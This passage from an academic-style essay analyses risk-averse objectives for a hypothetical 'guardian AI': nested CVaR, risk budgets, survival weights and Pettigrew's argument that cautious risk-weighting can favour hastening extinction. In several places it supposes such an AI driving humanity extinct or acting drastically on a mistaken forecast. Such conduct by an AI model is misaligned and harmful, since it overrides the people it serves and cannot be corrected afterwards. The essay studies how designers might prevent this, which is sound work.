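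Muni and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that crosses a map to reach a goal. The penalty is 1 for each step and 10 for entering a crater, and the robot sometimes moves in the wrong direction. The program stored values for 5,000 levels of the benchmark, and they ran 10,000 test journeys for each tail level, from 1% to 100%. As the tail level fell, the robot took a longer, safer route and entered fewer craters. A version that learned by trial and error performed much like one that was given the map's probabilities, except at tail levels of 50% to 60%, where the robot was switching between routes. One training run was enough for every tail level because each level starts from its own benchmark.

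The cost is a larger table of values, especially at small tail levels. The guaranteed error in CVaR is at most

γΔ / ((1 − γ)α)

where Δ is the spacing between stored benchmark levels. If rewards lie between −1 and 0, γ is 0.99 and the tail level is 1%, guaranteeing an error below one unit takes about two million levels for each ordinary state. The actual error may be much smaller than this bound. But Muni and colleagues tested only problems small enough to store in a table, and a guardian AI would need an approximation, such as a neural network, that these results do not cover.

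### Nesting the criterion

A designer can instead accept the step-by-step criterion and make it the AI's actual objective. Working backwards from the end of the run, the agent calculates

V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + ρ(V(s′)) ]

Here s′ is the uncertain next state and ρ is a risk measure, such as CVaR. Replacing ρ with the average gives the ordinary rule for an MDP without discounting. Ruszczyński and Zhang cite a proof that every time-consistent measure with a few natural properties has this nested form. One of these properties is that adding a guaranteed cost to a plan raises its measured risk by that amount.

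If ρ depends only on the current state and what can follow from it, researchers call the result a Markov risk measure. The agent then has an optimal policy that depends only on the state and the stage of the run. In the coin example, such an agent refuses the gamble both before the toss and after a loss. It never has to change its plan partway through, but it rejects a plan with a better whole-run CVaR.

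*Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (Zhang and Godin, 2026) compares the two approaches in a simulated financial market. A trader sells a one-year option on four bank stocks for about $12, then trades the stocks on each of 252 days to offset possible losses. One agent minimised its average loss in the worst 5% of whole years. Six others applied CVaR at 5% anew each day and differed in how they learned to estimate risk. The results come from 10,000 simulated price paths.

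| Result | Whole-run agent | Six step-by-step agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average profit over the year | $0.22 | −$1.09 to −$1.13 |
| Average loss in the worst 5%, one-year option | $4.16 | $4.84 to $5.37 |
| Average loss in the worst 5%, six-month option | $4.35 | $3.64 to $3.98 |
| Average loss in the worst 5%, two-month option | $4.63 | $3.58 to $3.68 |

Over the full year, the step-by-step agents earned about $1.30 less on average than the whole-run agent and lost more in bad cases. They did better than it on options with six months or less to run, although all the agents had trained on one-year options. The whole-run agent protected the trader who started at the beginning of the year at the expense of one who arrived later. A guardian AI that optimised a whole-run criterion from its launch date could similarly favour the people alive at launch over those who inherit its plan.

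The nested criterion exaggerated the danger far more than the agents' behaviour suggests. At a tail level of 5%, it put their risk at $108 to $138, or 6.6 to 8.4 times the whole-year CVaR of the other agent. Across the four tail levels tested, the ratio ranged from about 5 at 7.5% to almost 19 at 1%. (Both figures in each ratio appear to include the $12 option price, unlike the losses in the table.) Even these estimates were too low. When Zhang and Godin recalculated two of them with a slower method, $137 rose to $150 and $108 to $154.

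At a tail level of 1%, the whole-run agent's average loss in the worst 1% of years was $9.42. Four of the six step-by-step agents had a smaller average loss in those years, even though they were not trained to minimise it. Zhang and Godin suggest that the whole-run agent had too few extreme cases to learn from. A guardian AI guarding against much rarer events would have even fewer, so the theoretical advantage of a whole-run criterion could disappear in training.

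### Milder steps

Nesting is less severe with a gentler risk measure. Ruszczyński and Zhang use one that draws two possible next states at random and gives extra weight to the worse one. In their experiments, this measure increases the weight of a rare event by at most 50% at each step, whereas CVaR at 10% can multiply it by ten.

In one test, an agent assigned eight workers to jobs as the jobs arrived. With known rewards, the cautious policy lowered the average reward by 0.7% and the standard deviation, a measure of how much results vary, by 3.8%. In an eight-stage task where the agent divided money among five uncertain options, it lowered the average reward by 0.4% and the standard deviation by 2.8%. The reductions in average reward are small, but a lower standard deviation does not necessarily mean that the worst outcomes are less likely.

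Even mild risk aversion compounds when an agent applies it at every stage. Ruszczyński and Zhang give a bound on how much an agent loses while it learns. For eight stages, one factor in the bound is 255 if the agent counts only the worse of two draws at each stage, compared with 8 if it uses plain averages. For 20 stages, the factor is over a million, compared with 20. They note that exponential growth of this kind is unavoidable in general.

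A designer could try to offset the compounding by using a very mild tail level at each step. For the maximum weight on an event to match that of whole-run CVaR at 1%, the tail level for each of 1,000 yearly steps would have to be about 99.5%. But a single step at that level can multiply a probability by only about 1.005, so a catastrophe that struck without warning would get almost no extra weight. A stricter yearly level would give sudden disasters substantial weight but make the AI extremely cautious about slow ones, so no single yearly level matches the whole-run criterion on both.

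### What other people need to know

An AI that recalculates whole-run CVaR at every step is the hardest to predict, because its published plan doesn't reliably show what it will do. Each remedy removes this problem, but observers need to know different things for each one.

Nesting requires the least information from an observer, who can work out the AI's next action from its model, the current state and the stage, without knowing the past. Judging whether that action is sensible is harder. Muni and colleagues point out that nested criteria need not correspond to the tail of the overall distribution and that their policies tend to be harder to interpret. A government could easily verify that an AI was applying CVaR at 2% every month and still not realise that the AI would prefer a sudden 1% danger to a gradual 0.1% one.

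Two AIs with the same benchmark can act differently in the same situation because one has collected more reward in the past. Observers therefore need to know an AI's running total of reward as well as its benchmark. If the AI publishes both, others can predict its choices, provided that they agree on how to measure the total. Such agreement is easy to reach for a trader's profits but much harder for benefits to humanity.

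The best arrangement seems to be a limit on the total chance of catastrophe over the whole run, with a public record of the risk already taken. The record has to include risks that turned out well, since the AI does not regain its allowance by surviving them. Outsiders could then see how much remains, just as they can compare a fishing quota with ICES's forecasts. The record would be only as accurate as the AI's estimates, but anyone who disputed an entry could see the error.

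Such a limit also needs an end date, which civilisation does not have. If the AI were allowed the same risk every century forever, a catastrophe would eventually be almost certain. The designer could instead allow 0.5% in the first century and half as much in each century after that, so that the total never exceeded 1%. The allowance for the tenth century would be about 0.001%, and people living then would have had no say in how earlier generations used the rest.

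## Whether extinction is the worst outcome and inaction is safe

Like every other criterion so far, a limit on the total chance of catastrophe depends on someone first judging which outcomes are worst and how much risk remains if the AI forbids everything. In the running example, nothing is worse than the catastrophe and Forbid carries no risk. Changing either assumption can completely change the AI's choices.

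### Pettigrew's argument

In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) questions the ranking of outcomes. He addresses longtermists, who think the most urgent priority is to ensure a long and good future for humanity. His model has four futures. One unit of utility is a year of extraordinarily happy life, and nonexistence has a value of zero.

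| Future | What happens | Utility | Probability now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long happy | 10 billion people at a time live very happily for a billion years | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Middling | Humanity has a long mediocre future or a shorter happy one | 10¹¹ | about 99% |
| Extinction | Humanity dies out within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long miserable | 10 billion people at a time suffer for a billion years, perhaps as slaves of a small oligarchy | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

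A donor can keep their money or give it to one of two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100,000. The Quiet End Foundation, which works towards a peaceful and painless end to humanity, raises it by the same amount. The chances of the other three futures rise or fall in proportion.

A donor who maximises expected utility gives to the Happy Future Fund, because the donation adds about a billion units. Saving a hundred young children from a fatal illness would add only about 7,000 years of life.

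Risk-weighted expected utility reverses the ranking. With r(p) = p^1.5, the weight on the long happy future falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 32 million, while the weight on the long miserable future rises from 1 in 10 million to 1.5 in 10 million. The miserable future gets almost five times the weight of the happy one, so a donor with this attitude prefers the Quiet End Foundation. The attitude is not extreme, since someone who has it values a 50% chance of 100 units about as much as a guaranteed 35. On Pettigrew's figures, the ranking reverses at an exponent of about 1.4, well below the 2.5 that roughly matches Buchak's limit of reasonable caution.

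Pettigrew finds that the result holds whatever the initial chance of extinction for exponents of 1.5 or more. Other changes can overturn it. If art, science and other achievements made the long happy future more than about 2.5 times as good, a donor with an exponent of 1.5 would return to the Happy Future Fund. With an exponent of 1.6, even an eightfold increase would not change the donor's choice.

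The probability of the long miserable future matters even more. If it were one in a billion instead of one in ten million, the exponent would have to exceed about 230 before the donor preferred the Quiet End Foundation. Hastening extinction also gives up some chance of the middling future, and at one in a billion that loss outweighs the misery avoided. The argument therefore depends on a probability that nobody knows to within a factor of 100.

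Other cautious criteria lead to similar results. An AI that maximises CVaR prefers the Quiet End Foundation at almost every tail level up to about 99.999%, because the long happy future is so unlikely that it falls outside the tail. Maximin ranks the three options equally, since the miserable future is possible under all of them, but it would favour any plan that made extinction certain. An AI that guards against the worst model would also favour extinction if its uncertainty set included a model in which the miserable future was more than about 100 times as likely.

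### Whose attitude to risk should count

Pettigrew's second argument applies even to people who are not cautious themselves. He imagines the leader of eight roped hikers, who must choose between a dangerous climb and a safe descent and can't consult the others. All eight value the summit and fear injury equally, but three are too cautious to want to continue. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, and concludes that when we might harm others, we should use an average of their attitudes to risk that gives extra weight to the more cautious attitudes. Most people are risk-averse, so a donor who follows this rule may have to favour hastening extinction, whatever their own attitude to risk.

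Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, objects that Pettigrew's method does not respect people's attitudes. In his example, one of 100 tickets decides how much money two equally cautious people receive:

| Gamble | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | Afryea $1m, Beom-seok $0 | Afryea $5m, Beom-seok $1m | Afryea $0, Beom-seok $1m |
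| F | Afryea $1m, Beom-seok $0 | Afryea $1m, Beom-seok $5m | Afryea $1m, Beom-seok $0 |

Both people prefer F, which guarantees Afryea $1 million and gives Beom-seok a 10% chance of $5 million instead of an 11% chance of $1 million. But E and F pay out the same two amounts on every ticket, so total welfare is the same. Pettigrew applies the group's attitude to total welfare, so his method ranks E and F equally.

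To respect both people, we would have to evaluate the gamble for each of them and then combine the results. Mogensen argues that this fails for the long-run future, because different people exist in each of the four futures and a person has no level of welfare in a future where they never exist. He considers grouping outcomes by who exists in them, but this can rank a gamble lower merely because it might add a person whose life is worth living. He knows of no method that respects attitudes to risk and also works when it is uncertain who will exist.

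Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, use a similar pair of gambles to argue that people's attitudes to risk do not show what is in their interests. If so, we have little reason to adopt those attitudes unless we act as people's elected representatives or legal proxies. They think a duty not to expose others to significant risks of harm without consent would explain the hiking case more naturally, but they do not claim that this duty exists. The duty would also explain why a surgeon may perform a risky but beneficial operation on a consenting patient without first asking how cautious the patient is.

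Their other objection is that our choices affect which attitudes to risk future people will have. For example, a parent might be able to have a child now, who will grow up cautious and is equally likely to be very happy or very unhappy, or wait and have a different child, who will grow up to love risk and is certain to be satisfied. Either choice is wrong by the attitude of the child it produces, because a cautious attitude favours the certainty of waiting and a risk-loving one favours the gamble of having a child now.

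These are good reasons to doubt that we owe it to future people to be as cautious as Pettigrew suggests. They do not affect his first argument, which requires only that the decision-maker be cautious, as an AI built with r(p) = p^1.5 would be.

### Reducing misery without extinction

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh give a third reply that applies to both arguments. Suppose we can lower the chance of the long miserable future by a fixed amount. Whatever our attitude to risk, it is better to move that probability to the middling or the long happy future than to extinction, because both are better than extinction. In Pettigrew's model, the Quiet End Foundation lowers the chance of misery by only about one in a trillion. A charity that achieved the same reduction by working against permanent totalitarianism would be a better choice, even for a very cautious donor.

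They also doubt that anyone could end humanity peacefully. The founder of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement concedes that this would require everyone on Earth to comply. Any other route would probably involve violence or disaster, which could leave survivors in the kind of world the donor wanted to prevent.

This reply is the most convincing of the three, but a guardian AI can use it only if its options include a direct way to reduce misery. An AI that had to choose between the two charities would still choose the Quiet End Foundation.

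Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also show that risk-weighted utility can recommend extinction for strange reasons. Suppose there is a 30% chance that civilisations on two planets both become dystopias, worth −100 each, and a 70% chance that both become utopias, worth 100 each. With r(p) = p², the gamble on one planet is worth −2, so a cautious agent would rather end its own civilisation. If the agent waits, it has a 50% chance of gaining the technology to reach the other planet and prevent the same gamble there. Yet waiting is worth −15.5, compared with −2 for extinction now, because it adds the possibility that both planets are empty, which reduces the weight on the best outcome more than the weight on the worst. An agent that objects to a gamble should welcome a chance to stop it elsewhere, so this result is a reason to distrust the theory when it recommends something as drastic as extinction.

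### Putting extinction last by stipulation

A risk limit on extinction avoids Pettigrew's conclusion because it never compares extinction with misery. Lexical priority for survival also avoids it, because it always selects the Happy Future Fund. The survival-weighted objective does too, because its plain average of benefits already favours the Happy Future Fund on Pettigrew's figures, and its penalty for extinction favours the fund further.

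An AI with such an objective can ignore almost any amount of suffering as long as people survive. Suppose that Forbid requires so much surveillance that it carries a 1% chance of a permanent tyranny, worth −1,000, but still no chance of extinction. Its expected benefit falls from 10 to −0.1. An AI that gives survival lexical priority still chooses Forbid, as does one with a risk limit below 0.1%. An AI with a survival weight does count the tyranny, but the weight needed for it to choose Forbid over Supervise rises only from 49,940 to 60,040. Maximin, which favoured Forbid before the risk of tyranny was added, now ranks it last.

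The designer could define catastrophe to include tyranny. The chance of catastrophe would then be 1% under both Permit and Forbid and 0.1% under Supervise, so an AI that minimised that chance would supervise the technology. But this definition counts tyranny and extinction as equally bad. If the designer decided that a long enough tyranny was worse, and the AI could avoid it only by risking extinction, Pettigrew's problem would return.

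There is still a practical case for the stipulation. Thornley and MacAskill worried that an AI with CARA utility over human welfare might drive humanity extinct to rule out a hellish future. An error in one estimated probability could lead a risk-weighted AI to do the same, and nobody could correct the error afterwards. A designer can forbid the AI to cause extinction without claiming that extinction is the worst possible outcome, and can set a separate limit on the chance of lasting misery.

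### When forbidding is also dangerous

The assumption that Forbid is safe conflicts with the objection that precautions create risks of their own. Sunstein (2003) argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that inaction also creates risks, so the strong principle forbids every option and leads "in no direction at all".

Suppose the new technology could stop a pandemic that might otherwise end civilisation. If the AI forbids the technology, there is a 0.2% chance of catastrophe. The chances under Permit and Supervise already include the pandemic, so they stay at 1% and 0.1%. The expected benefit of Forbid is now 0.998 × 10 = 9.98.

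| Rule | Choice if Forbid has no risk | Choice if Forbid has a 0.2% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Forbid | All three tie |
| Risk limit of 0.05% | Forbid | No option is within the limit |
| CVaR, α = 0.1% | Forbid | All three tie |
| Lexical priority | Forbid | Supervise |
| Survival weight of 100,000 | Forbid | Supervise |

Sunstein's objection applies to maximin and the strict risk limit, since neither determines what the AI should do. The last two rules still give an answer, but it is no longer Forbid. Supervise now has both a lower chance of catastrophe and a higher benefit, so the AI would not choose Forbid at any survival weight.

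Even a smaller risk makes a ban much harder to justify. The table shows how high the survival weight M must be before the AI prefers Forbid to Supervise.

| Chance of catastrophe under Forbid | Survival weight needed for a ban |
|---|---|
| 0% | 49,940 |
| 0.05% | 99,890 |
| 0.09% | 499,490 |
| 0.1% or more | No weight is high enough |

The ban therefore depended as much on the assumption that forbidding carries no risk as on the weight. A designer might spend months debating whether the weight M should be 60,000 or 100,000, yet leave the risk of Forbid at zero because nobody had estimated it. With a weight of 60,000, a risk of about 0.017% under Forbid is enough to change the AI's choice.

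A danger that is the same under every option has a different effect. Pettigrew assumes a 1% chance of extinction within a century if nobody donates, and he cites Toby Ord's estimate of one in six. If a background danger adds an independent 1% chance of catastrophe to each option in the original example, the totals become 1.99% for Permit, about 1.1% for Supervise and 1% for Forbid. Maximin again ranks all three equally, and no option meets a risk limit of 0.5%. An AI with a survival weight makes the same choices as before, because the background danger shrinks every difference between the scores by 1%. A designer who sets a risk limit must therefore say whether it covers the total chance of catastrophe or only the part that the AI's choice affects.

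### Comparing all options in the same way

The simplest reply to Sunstein is to estimate the risk of every option, including doing nothing, and apply the same rule to each, as Hansson asked. The survival-weighted objective, lexical priority, CVaR and risk-weighted utility can all do this, because each assigns a value to every option. Maximin also treats the options symmetrically, but here it leaves them tied.

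Applying the same rule to every option makes the AI depend on its estimate for Forbid, which may be the hardest of the three to make. Researchers can study a technology that exists, but they can't observe the disasters that a banned one would have prevented. Quiggin argued that models generally leave out some dangers. If the AI's model omits more of the dangers of forbidding than of permitting, the AI will still be biased towards bans.

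### Requiring a precaution to pass its own test

Steel's consistency test is weaker, requiring only that a rule not prohibit the precaution it recommends. When Forbid has a 0.2% risk of catastrophe, a rule against any such risk fails the test because it prohibits all three options. A rule against risks above 0.1% passes and recommends Supervise.

Risk limits and harm budgets can express this test directly, since a limit is consistent if at least one policy meets it. Training can also reveal that a limit is inconsistent. With a harm budget of 0.05%, the AI eventually settles on Supervise, which is still 0.05 percentage points over budget, so the penalty for harm never stops rising. A designer who sees this should suspect that no option meets the budget.

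The other criteria pass the test automatically because they rank the options instead of rejecting any. But passing does not show that a precaution is good. With a limit of 0.5%, both Supervise and Forbid pass, although Forbid is worse in every respect. Steel needs his efficiency test to exclude Forbid, just as a chance constraint needs to be combined with maximising expected benefit.

Sachs's *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* defends the strong principle as a burden of proof. Firms must research the risks of their products before any harm occurs, but the principle does not demand zero risk or ignore trade-offs. This answers the charge of paralysis, because a firm that shows its product is safe enough may sell it. The defense is less helpful when the ban is the dangerous option. The developer of the new technology would have to show that supervised use is safe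 enough, but nobody would have to show that forbidding it is. If the developer failed, the AI would default to the ban, which has twice the chance of catastrophe.

### Harms done and harms allowed

Someone could defend the ban by saying that causing a catastrophe is worse than failing to prevent one. Many people blame a person who pushes a stranger into a river more than one who does not jump in to help. A duty to avoid unconsented harm, like the one Kowalczyk and Venkatesh describe, would also support the ban if it covered only the harm we cause. If the AI permits or supervises the technology and it destroys civilisation, the AI has contributed to the disaster, whereas if it forbids the technology and a pandemic follows, it has only allowed the pandemic.

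An MDP can represent the difference between catastrophes that the AI causes and those it allows if the designer creates a separate error state for each kind. With a survival weight, each kind then gets its own penalty. Suppose a catastrophe that the AI causes has a penalty of 100,000, and all the risk under Supervise is of this kind. Supervise then scores −40.06, and the AI chooses Forbid only if the penalty for an allowed catastrophe is below 25,020, about a quarter of the penalty for causing one. Under lexical priority, the AI could first minimise the chance of causing a catastrophe, which always leads to Forbid here. A constrained MDP could have a separate harm budget for each kind. Maximin, CVaR and risk-weighted utility distinguish outcomes only by their value, so the designer would have to give the same catastrophe a lower value when the AI had caused it.

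This is a poor reply for a guardian AI. Its task is to prevent catastrophes, and people who die in a pandemic lose as much as those who die in an accident with the technology. A stronger reason to distinguish between causing harm and allowing it is distrust of the AI. If the AI counts every catastrophe it fails to prevent as its own doing, it may act drastically on a mistaken forecast. A lower penalty for allowed harm makes that less likely.

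The distinction between causing and allowing harm may not even support the ban. Forbidding a technology is an action, and enforcing the ban may take force. If an AI stops a laboratory from releasing a vaccine and an epidemic follows, someone who thinks that causing harm is worse than allowing it could reasonably say that the AI caused the deaths. The 0.2% risk would then count in full against Forbid.
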